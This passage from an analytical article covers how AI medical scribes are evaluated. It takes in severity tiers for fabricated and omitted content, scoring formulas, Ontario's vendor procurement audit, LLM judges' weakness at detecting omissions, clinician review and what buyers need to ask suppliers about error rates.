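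Somil and colleagues combine the two approaches by ranking the categories themselves. They tested four models on handwritten prescriptions, with 600 transcriptions from each model. Their top tier contains invented drugs and wrong active ingredients, which "can directly harm a patient". The second contains invented clinical details such as diagnoses, allergies and tests, and the third contains administrative details such as the prescriber's registration. They count each tier separately instead of relying on one overall rate.

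| Model | Invented medications | All fabrications | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 1,771 | 8.91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 1,837 | 14.75% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 1,366 | 8.75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 2,211 | 16.38% |

GPT-5.6 had the second-lowest overall rate but the most fabrications in the dangerous tier. A buyer who compared only overall rates would think it about as safe as Muse Spark, which made a quarter fewer dangerous fabrications. Most of these fabrications were wrong guesses about the active ingredient of a real product, a task scribes face less often, so the figures don't apply directly to AI-written notes. But any rate that blends the tiers could produce the same kind of reversal in ranking.

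The tiers have weak spots. A wrong dose of a real drug is outside the top tier because it is a misreading rather than an invention. It still earns no credit for accuracy, since Somil and colleagues give no partial marks on safety-relevant fields. An invented allergy is only in the second tier, although it could keep a patient from getting the right drug.

Here is how the different rules would treat a note that doubles the dose of a drug the patient really takes.

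| Rule | Verdict on a doubled dose |
|---|---|
| Safety floor | Error |
| Abridge | Major, moderate or minimal, depending on the likely harm |
| Lyrebird Health | Depends on the likely harm; well short of its tenfold example |
| Somil and colleagues | No credit for the entry, but not a top-tier fabrication |
| Asgari and colleagues | Major if it could change the patient's treatment |

Reviewers who agree about what the source contains will reach the same verdict under the safety floor, but they are less likely to agree on how harmful an error is. In one exercise, a physician's harm grades matched those from the written rubric used by Fox and colleagues for 14 of 20 missing facts and differed by one step for the other six. That is close enough to sort errors roughly, but a one-step difference matters if it decides whether a note passes.

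A severity rule works better than the list when the list doesn't separate minor errors from serious ones. Lyrebird Health cites a slight variation in the timing of routine follow-up as an example of a minimal error. The "4–8 weeks" in the published note might count as minimal by that standard, but it still breaches the floor.

### Scoring two notes

Most evaluators want a number for the whole note. Draper and colleagues offer two ways to calculate one. If *w* is the average of the doctors' ratings for an error:

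linear score = *w*

exponential score = e^*w* − e

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A note's total score is the sum of its error scores, and a lower total is better.

| Rating | Meaning | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not relevant | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Negligible | 2 | 4.67 |
| 3 | Somewhat relevant | 3 | 17.4 |
| 4 | Very relevant | 4 | 51.9 |
| 5 | Fatal | 5 | 146 |

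In a hypothetical example, Note A has only one error, an insulin dose ten times too high, which is rated 5. Note B has ten trivial errors, each rated 2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 5 | 20 |
| Exponential score | 146 | 46.7 |

On the linear score, Note A looks four times better than Note B, even though Note A could kill the patient and Note B's errors are trivial. Three trivial errors would be enough to make Note B look worse. The exponential score ranks the notes correctly, and Note B would need 32 trivial errors to reverse that ranking.

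The exponential score can understate the severity of errors that doctors disagree about, because Draper and colleagues average the doctors' ratings before applying the formula. If two doctors rate an error 5 (potentially fatal) and two rate it 3, the average is 4 and the score is 51.9. Applying the formula to each rating first and then averaging the results would give about 82.

Taylor and colleagues use a simpler score, with up to one point each for freedom from accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. The physicians' severity rating determines the deduction:

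points for each kind = 1 − (0.2 × severity)

A note with one hallucination rated 5 and no other errors gets 3 points out of 4, which is more than the 2.8 given to a note with an inclusion, an omission and a hallucination, each rated 2. In the pilot, 19 of the 356 notes had an error rated 4 or 5, but only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight notes with a serious error still scored 3 or higher.

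General quality scores can track safety even less closely. Draper and colleagues also had a doctor rate the Bristol notes on a standard documentation scale, which covers qualities such as clarity and organization. Five of the seven products had median scores of at least 45.5 out of 50, although none was free of errors. The scale correlated only weakly with the harm scores. According to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, researchers at the scribe vendor Suki argue that this type of scale may not reliably detect an invented dose because it was not designed for the errors that language models make.

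An evaluator cannot determine from any of these totals when to reject a note. Draper and colleagues warn that neither their harm scores nor the documentation scale has a validated threshold for what is clinically acceptable.

### How Ontario bought its scribes

A gate is a criterion that a note or product must meet to pass, whatever its other scores. Ontario, Canada, scored AI scribe vendors without one. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the provincial purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, chose 20 approved vendors. Vendors first vouched for their own compliance, and the agency then scored them out of 530 points. A vendor needed 371 points to be approved, with no minimum for any single criterion.

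| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors | Highest possible total with a zero here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 371 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 410 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 | 467 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 | 510 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the total score. The average approved vendor scored 405 points overall, including 12 for accuracy, so it would have passed even with a zero for accuracy. Domestic presence was nearly a requirement, because a vendor with no points for it would have needed full marks on everything else to pass.

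The accuracy test consisted of two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved products recorded the wrong drug. Nine fabricated information, including the statement "no masses found", though nobody had discussed masses in the recording. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

If Supply Ontario had rejected any product with a wrong drug or a fabrication, no more than eight of the 20 could have passed. Possibly none would have, because the auditor doesn't report how many products had both kinds of error. This rule would not have addressed the missing mental health details.

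The auditor recommended giving accuracy, security, privacy and bias controls more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weights but agreed to set minimum scores. The minimum scores matter more, because one for accuracy can rule out a bidder that scores zero on it, whatever its weight. Without one, the pass mark of 371 out of 530 means accuracy would have to be worth more than 159 points, or 30% of the total, before a zero guaranteed rejection. But Supply Ontario mentioned only security and privacy when it agreed to minimum scores, so it is unclear whether future bidders will face one for accuracy.

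Two consultations are also too few for a gate to work well. Suppose a product makes no errors in *n* test notes. The highest error rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For two notes, *p* is about 78%, so a product could make no errors in Ontario's test and still make errors in most of its notes. For 100 notes, *p* is about 3%. Vendors also produced their test notes offline, without evaluators watching. They had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the results, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best note.

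Almost every product will make an error if the test is large enough. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes with at least one verified failure, including omissions, ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products. A hospital that required no errors in 100 notes would probably have to reject every product. It makes more sense to apply the gate strictly to each note, so that a draft with a known breach goes back for correction, and to set a maximum breach rate for the product.

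### Ranking breaches without excusing them

The main objection to a gate is that it treats trivial and grave errors alike. The physicians in the California pilot reported medication errors at every severity from 0 to 5. In one note, an instruction to continue a drug under certain conditions became "take for one month", which the physician rated 2. A false statement that a patient was taking methadone got a 3, and a wrong dose in a plan got a 4. All three notes fail under the floor. A note with one mild breach also gets the same result as a note with ten grave ones, so the result does little to help a developer decide what to fix first.

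An evaluator can meet most of this objection by first judging whether a claim breaches the floor, yes or no, and then grading how much harm the breach could do. The grade determines how urgently someone should deal with the breach. Abridge's scheme already separates these two steps. A hospital could use the severity grades to decide which breaches should interrupt doctors before they sign the note, or to choose between two products with the same breach rate.

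A breach should fail even when its severity is rated low, because the harm from an error often depends on facts that the evaluator doesn't have. Draper and colleagues' example of a negligible error, using a brand name instead of a generic one, is fair for most drugs but not for a transplant patient's tacrolimus. Similarly, an extra 200 mg of ibuprofen is unimportant for most adults but risky for someone with kidney disease. Correcting the entry usually takes a few seconds, so there is little to gain from assuming the error is harmless.

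An evaluator could also fail any note with an error outside the listed categories that clinicians rate as major. This could include unsupported claims, such as an invented allergy or a false denial of chest pain, and omissions, such as the missing CT scan. These verdicts would be less consistent than verdicts on the listed categories because they depend on someone's estimate of harm, but without them such notes would pass.

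Including omissions would also guard against developers passing a strict gate by having the scribe leave more fields blank, even when the doctor stated the dose clearly. In the prescription test, Muse Spark had the fewest fabrications of the four models but also left the most readable fields empty. Reducing fabrications doesn't always increase omissions, however. When Asgari and colleagues rewrote one of their prompts, partly to let the model enter "unknown" for missing information, major hallucinations in 25 notes fell from four to one and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. A developer who measured only hallucinations would have missed the larger improvement. The researchers changed several instructions at once, so the "unknown" option may not account for all of these reductions.

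## How breaches are found and why counts differ

Two careful evaluators can find very different numbers of breaches in the same notes. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes. When they re-reviewed a sample and changed only the instruction to the reviewer, the share of affected notes rose from about 28% to 97%.

### How the audit arrived at 618 findings

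The researchers ran 142 consultations through the three products in June and August 2026. In 57 of them, British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40 themselves. One product wrote two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes in total.

Claude Opus 5 then searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each targeted one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth covered any other kind. The searches produced 13,678 suspected errors, and the model rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Nobody checked the other 7,780, so some real errors may have been missed.

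Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, compared each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. Fox and colleagues told both to reject a candidate if they could defend the note or were in doubt. A reviewer could defend a note by arguing that it made a reasonable inference, followed normal documentation practice or contained an error too small to matter. If the two disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. The panel upheld 618 candidates, or 10.5%, which the researchers estimate represent about 265 distinct errors.

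The reviewers accepted reasonable inferences, so the findings are errors that remain even under a forgiving reading. They are not a count of safety floor breaches, because a reviewer could dismiss a small dose error as immaterial, which the floor doesn't allow. The findings also include omissions (143) and invented names and sexes (93), which the floor doesn't list and which together make up 38% of the total.

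Invented identity was the second-largest group of findings and occurred in all three products. Excluding this group lowers the share of affected notes from 31.3% to 27.3%.

A share of notes also sounds worse than a share of claims. The published note about stomach pain contained 48 claims. If each claim in such a note had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be:

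1 − 0.99^48 ≈ 38%

A vendor could therefore describe the same product as 99% accurate or as wrong in more than a third of notes.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. The share of affected notes was 43.4% for the British consultations, 28.3% for the American ones, and lower still for the scenarios the researchers had written, so those scenarios didn't inflate the overall rate.

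### What clinicians made of the findings

A physician on the research team reviewed 21 of the 618 upheld findings without knowing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with 20. An independent clinician reviewed 12 others and agreed with all 12. This suggests that few of the 618 are false alarms, although the two clinicians checked only 33.

The researchers also mixed in 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. According to Fox and colleagues, a rejection means only that a reviewer could defend the note under the audit's rules, so a rejected candidate may still be an error. The panel rejected 1,697 candidates of this kind. If half were genuine by the clinicians' standard, the number of findings would more than double.

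The two clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to accept any item already flagged as an error. Including some items deliberately mislabeled as errors would have tested this.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, so they could benefit if buyers conclude that scribes need more evaluation. They used none of their commercial products in the audit and published their prompts, verdicts and code. But the scribe vendors' terms kept them from publishing the notes in full, so outsiders can rerun the method on other notes but can't fully check the original findings.

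### Which suspected errors survived review

The panel upheld some kinds of error far more often than others.

| Kind of suspected error | Reviewed | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Reversed denial or report | 167 | 24 | 14.4% |
| Found in the open search | 1,396 | 196 | 14.0% |
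| Left and right confused | 35 | 4 | 11.4% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 39 | 10.7% |
| History written as an examination | 225 | 18 | 8.0% |
| Note contradicts itself | 341 | 26 | 7.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

The percentages show the share of suspected errors that reviewers confirmed, not how often scribes make those errors. A suspected omission is easier to dismiss than a suspected wrong dose because the reviewer has to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note.

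If the panel had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, the omission search would have produced about 315 findings instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest group.

Reviewers rejected suspected wrong doses and fabrications least often in the table, which is encouraging because the safety floor is mainly meant to catch these errors. Planned tests recorded as done are also breaches, but the result for them is less encouraging, since reviewers rejected more than 95% of the suspected errors in that group.

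### The same suspected errors under two instructions

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the reviewers' instruction affected the count. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, containing 1,295 suspected errors, with the same evidence and settings. The model now had to uphold any error that a sensible reviewer would want fixed before the note was filed, even a minor or arguable one.

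The researchers call the original instruction strict and the new one lenient. These labels can confuse readers, because the "lenient" instruction holds the note to a stricter standard. Clearer names would be "reject if defensible" for the original and "report if worth correcting" for the new one.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Errors upheld | Share upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
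| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Reject if defensible | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Report if worth correcting | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised Claude's share from 9.3% to 79.0%. The second review, which used that instruction, kept every error that the full panel had upheld and added 889 more.

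The count also depended on the model. With the same "reject if defensible" instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude did. Adding GPT-5.5 and the tiebreaker to Claude's review barely changed the total, so a panel of models doesn't necessarily produce a more neutral count.

The 9.3% rate covers notes that no one could defend, and the 79.0% rate covers notes that someone should edit, so neither is the one true rate. A doctor about to sign a note might prefer the longer list of errors behind the 79.0% rate, while a hospital deciding whether to reject a product might prefer the shorter list.

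The experiment also tests whether a count of floor breaches would depend less on the evaluator's standard. The share upheld in the sample ranged from 2.8% to 30.8% across the larger categories under "reject if defensible", and from 63.0% to 94.3% under "report if worth correcting". The share for text under the wrong heading rose about twentyfold, from 4.3% to 88.5%, while the share for the category that started at 30.8% can have risen only about two- to threefold.

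A count restricted to easily checked errors would therefore vary less, but it would still vary, probably in part because reviewers can dismiss errors as immaterial. Under the floor, they can't dismiss dose errors this way, though they could still disagree about whether two phrases are equivalent.

### Why other audits find more omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of all errors in the audit by Fox and colleagues, compared with between 54% and 86% in the human-reviewed studies they cited for comparison. The studies used different scribes, consultations and rules for counting an omission.

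To see how their rules worked, the researchers had GPT-5.5 examine 40 suspected omissions that the panel had rejected. In 26 cases, the missing fact was too minor or not required in that kind of note. In 10 cases, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The panel accepted this, but another evaluator might count an allergy as missing if it appeared in the history but not on the allergy list. In three cases, GPT-5.5 thought the panel had been wrong, and in the remaining case, the fact was never in the transcript.

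The mix of errors also depends on the reviewer. Claude and GPT-5.5 reviewed the same list of candidate errors with the same instruction, but omissions made up 22.3% of the errors Claude upheld and 33.9% of those GPT-5.5 upheld.

The results nearly agree in the only comparison that uses the same unit, the share of notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues found them in 18%. Their methods differed so much that the similarity could be a coincidence, but it shows how misleading it is to compare a share of errors with a share of notes. Omissions can fall from 80% to 50% of all errors just because an evaluator finds more fabrications.

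### What automated judges can detect

For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same researchers created pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, then used them to test eight versions of an LLM judge. The flawed note had something added or altered in 202 pairs and a fact removed in 293. The judge versions differed in their instructions, in whether they gave a verdict or a score, and in whether they answered once or eight times.

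The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below its correct twin, with half credit for a tie:

paired score = P(flawed note rated lower) + ½ × P(tie)

A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

| What the judge checked | Answer | Added or altered content | Omissions | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged correct notes |
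|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for each statement | Yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Score, average of eight | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

In practice, an evaluator has one note and no correct twin to compare it with. For a judge that only passes or fails a note, the paired score can be converted into a more useful figure:

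share of flawed notes flagged − share of correct notes flagged = 2 × paired score − 1

The first judge in the table scored 0.875, which means a gap of 75 percentage points between the shares of faulty and correct notes it flagged. It flagged about 9% of correct notes, so it must have caught roughly 84% of those with added or altered content. That is good enough to be useful, but the judge would still miss about one faulty note in six.

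Asking the judge to also check completeness made it flag far more notes with omissions, but also far more correct ones. The researchers saw the same effect on 300 medical texts in which physicians had labeled the errors. None of these errors was an omission, yet adding the completeness check raised the share of correct texts that the judge flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. A developer who measured only how many errors the judge caught would have thought it had improved.

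The judges did better on omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed most omissions, and both did poorly when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

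The researchers did not let the eight basic judges reason before answering, because they wanted to match the cost limits of everyday use. When they gave one of their other prompts a reasoning budget, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669, so the basic judges' results don't set a limit on what current models can do.

The high scores on added and altered content support using LLM judges to look for floor breaches. But the researchers don't report separate results for doses, diagnoses and tests, or for errors that look ordinary. An invented penicillin allergy may be much easier to catch than an invented dose of 500 mg.

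### When a wrong dose leaves the score unchanged

Many medical evaluations use a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a serious error. They took AI answers to medical questions from three established benchmarks and used another model to insert one error at a time, drawn from 13 types. A grading model then scored the original and altered versions separately.

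The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. The best benchmark reached only 0.599 on the paired score. In one example, the altered answer gave a dose a hundred times too high, but the score barely changed.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked a sample of the altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or how the patient was managed. Wrong doses were among the errors that reviewers agreed were dangerous, but also among those the rubrics detected least.

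A rubric can miss an error because its author has to decide in advance what to check. If a criterion only requires the answer to recommend paracetamol, an answer with the wrong dose still meets it. Criteria written for a specific question worked better than general ones such as "the answer is accurate", but only if they covered the altered fact.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each type of error. This caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but the judge also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The second was to split the answer into claims and search for evidence on each. This method found and flagged about 78% of the inserted errors in 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and the researchers couldn't tell how many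 of those flags were correct.

These were answers to questions, not notes, so there was no transcript to check them against. A rubric for notes can avoid part of the problem. Its author can't predict which dose a scribe will invent, but can require the judge to list every dose in the note and look for its source in the consultation and the patient's chart, instead of the medical literature. That turns a general rule into specific checks, much as listing the transcript's facts did for omissions.

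A high rubric score is therefore weak evidence that a note meets the floor. If the rubric has 20 criteria and only one concerns doses, a note with a dangerous dose can still score 95%.

### Correcting, deleting or flagging

Once software has found a suspected breach, it can change the draft or leave the decision to the clinician. Abridge changes the draft before the clinician sees it. A model trained on more than 50,000 examples checks each claim and produces a written explanation, which a second system uses to decide whether to correct the claim, delete it or dismiss the suspected breach.

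How the software should fix a dose error depends on the source. If the doctor said 10 mg and the draft has 100 mg, the software can correct the dose. If nobody gave a dose, the software should remove the number but keep the drug, because deleting the whole entry would create a new error by leaving out the drug.

Automatic changes save the clinician time, but they can also introduce errors, such as deleting a true claim that the detector wrongly flagged. Abridge doesn't report how often its corrections were right or how often it removed a true claim. The company accepts that "no guardrail is perfect" and still has clinicians review each note, with a tool that shows the evidence behind each statement.

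Flagging a suspected error leaves the decision with the clinician. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each sentence of a hospital discharge summary with the patient's record and grades the evidence from strong support to direct contradiction. Like an inference-aware evaluator, it can treat long-term metformin use as weak support for a diabetes diagnosis. In a test on 50 patients, it found 90.9% of contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct.

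Nearly a quarter of the flags in the test by Ye and colleagues were wrong. They used software to generate the errors in the test, and the share of wrong flags would probably rise in ordinary notes, where errors are rarer. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences, or about 15 in every 1,000. If a detector caught 90.9% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of sound sentences (an assumed rate), it would raise about 13 correct flags and 49 wrong ones per 1,000 sentences.

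| | Sentences | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an error | 15 | 13 |
| Without an error | 985 | 49 |

Almost four out of five flags would be false alarms. A clinician who dismissed several in a row might stop reading them, and software that acted on them automatically would damage more sentences than it repaired. The software could reduce interruptions by alerting the clinician immediately only to possible breaches of the floor and listing the other flags at the end.

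### What the signing clinician catches

Vendors and regulators rely on clinicians to catch what the software misses. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, identifies clinician verification as the main safeguard and the clearest point of agreement in the guidance. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, makes this safeguard unstable.

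O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. An AI scribe's errors may be harder to spot because they usually come in fluent sentences, whereas speech recognition errors often produce phrases that make no sense. They also cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, a long time in a short appointment.

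Records of edits show that many clinicians change the parts of a note that the floor covers. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analyzed 713 edits from 200 notes at a Californian health system. Of these edits, 40% involved procedures, tests or laboratory orders, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement was. The AI drafts may have stated certainty correctly, or clinicians may not have noticed when a word like "possible" was missing.

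Edits can't show which errors clinicians missed, and some edits add details the scribe couldn't have known. Editing habits also vary widely. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of the British GPs who used scribes reported correcting nearly all their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

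Researchers can test clinicians' review directly by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the clinicians catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites one such test by Biro and colleagues (2025), who used AI-drafted messages to patients instead of notes. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. Unlike the LLM judges, they missed false statements about as often as omissions. A physician who was present at the consultation might do better, but would have to remember what was said.

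*From authoring to editing* makes the same criticism of the research as a whole. Review protects patients only if clinicians do it and do it well, but published studies of AI scribes have mostly measured time saved and workload. Fox and colleagues didn't measure review either. They expect plausible errors, such as invented dates, to get past reviewers, but they describe this as an inference.

### When clinicians are the measuring instrument

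Published error rates also depend on whether people or software review the notes. In a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes. Clinicians who reviewed the same notes without its help found errors in 6.2%. Bergman and colleagues all work for the scribe vendor whose product they evaluated.

In at least 18.2% of the notes, therefore, the software flagged an error and the clinicians did not. Either the clinicians missed many real errors or the software raised many false alarms, and the two rates alone can't show which. Asking more clinicians may not settle the question, because in the other preprint by Bergman's team, ten clinicians agreed only modestly about which flagged errors were genuine (the coefficient of 0.24 mentioned earlier).

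This disagreement limits every study that uses clinicians as the standard. If one doctor accepts a flagged error and another rejects it, a judge that agrees with the first is wrong according to the second. The disagreement is probably smaller for claims reviewers can check against the transcript, such as whether anyone stated a dose, but the published coefficient doesn't separate these claims from matters of opinion.

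Reviewers need to check human-written notes the same way before anyone can tell whether AI scribes are worse. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, but they cite another vendor evaluation, by Palm and colleagues (2025), in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physician-written notes from the same consultations. Doctors don't usually invent facts in a fifth of their notes, so the reviewers may have counted reasonable inferences or details that the doctor knew from elsewhere.

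### Asking a supplier for its error rate

NHS England published the third version of its guidance on AI scribes on July 29, 2026. According to Fox and colleagues, it requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors, omissions and other faults, and to keep auditing their notes. In the second version, NHS England said only that adopters' safety considerations "can include" clarifying the evidence on these rates.

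The second version also advised organizations to collect and analyze their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Independent monitoring matters because suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's registry of scribes, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

Fox and colleagues note that the guidance doesn't provide a standard way to calculate an error rate. Two suppliers could comply with figures of 6% and 24% even if their products were equally accurate. A supplier can also hide a severity threshold in its definition of an error. *DeepScore* (2024), another vendor's evaluation, reports that the vendor's notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counts an omission as a defect only if it is major or critical.

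A buyer therefore needs more than the rate:

- the instruction that reviewers followed, including whether they could dismiss an error as minor;
- the source facts, and whether the scribe had access to the patient's record;
- the unit, such as errors per claim or notes with at least one error;
- separate counts for drugs and doses, diagnoses, procedures and tests, and contradictions;
- the share of planted errors that the reviewers caught and the share of correct notes that they flagged.

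A category that nobody searched for should appear as "not measured" rather than zero. Fox and colleagues, for example, didn't search for biased language.

The most useful comparison runs competing products on the buyer's own consultations with one set of instructions. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to search and review their 565 notes, about 94 cents a note, though capturing the notes took longer. Sending real consultations to outside models would also require patient privacy agreements. The sample also needs to be large enough. With 115 notes, Fox and colleagues estimated that 27.8% contained an error, but the plausible range was 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.
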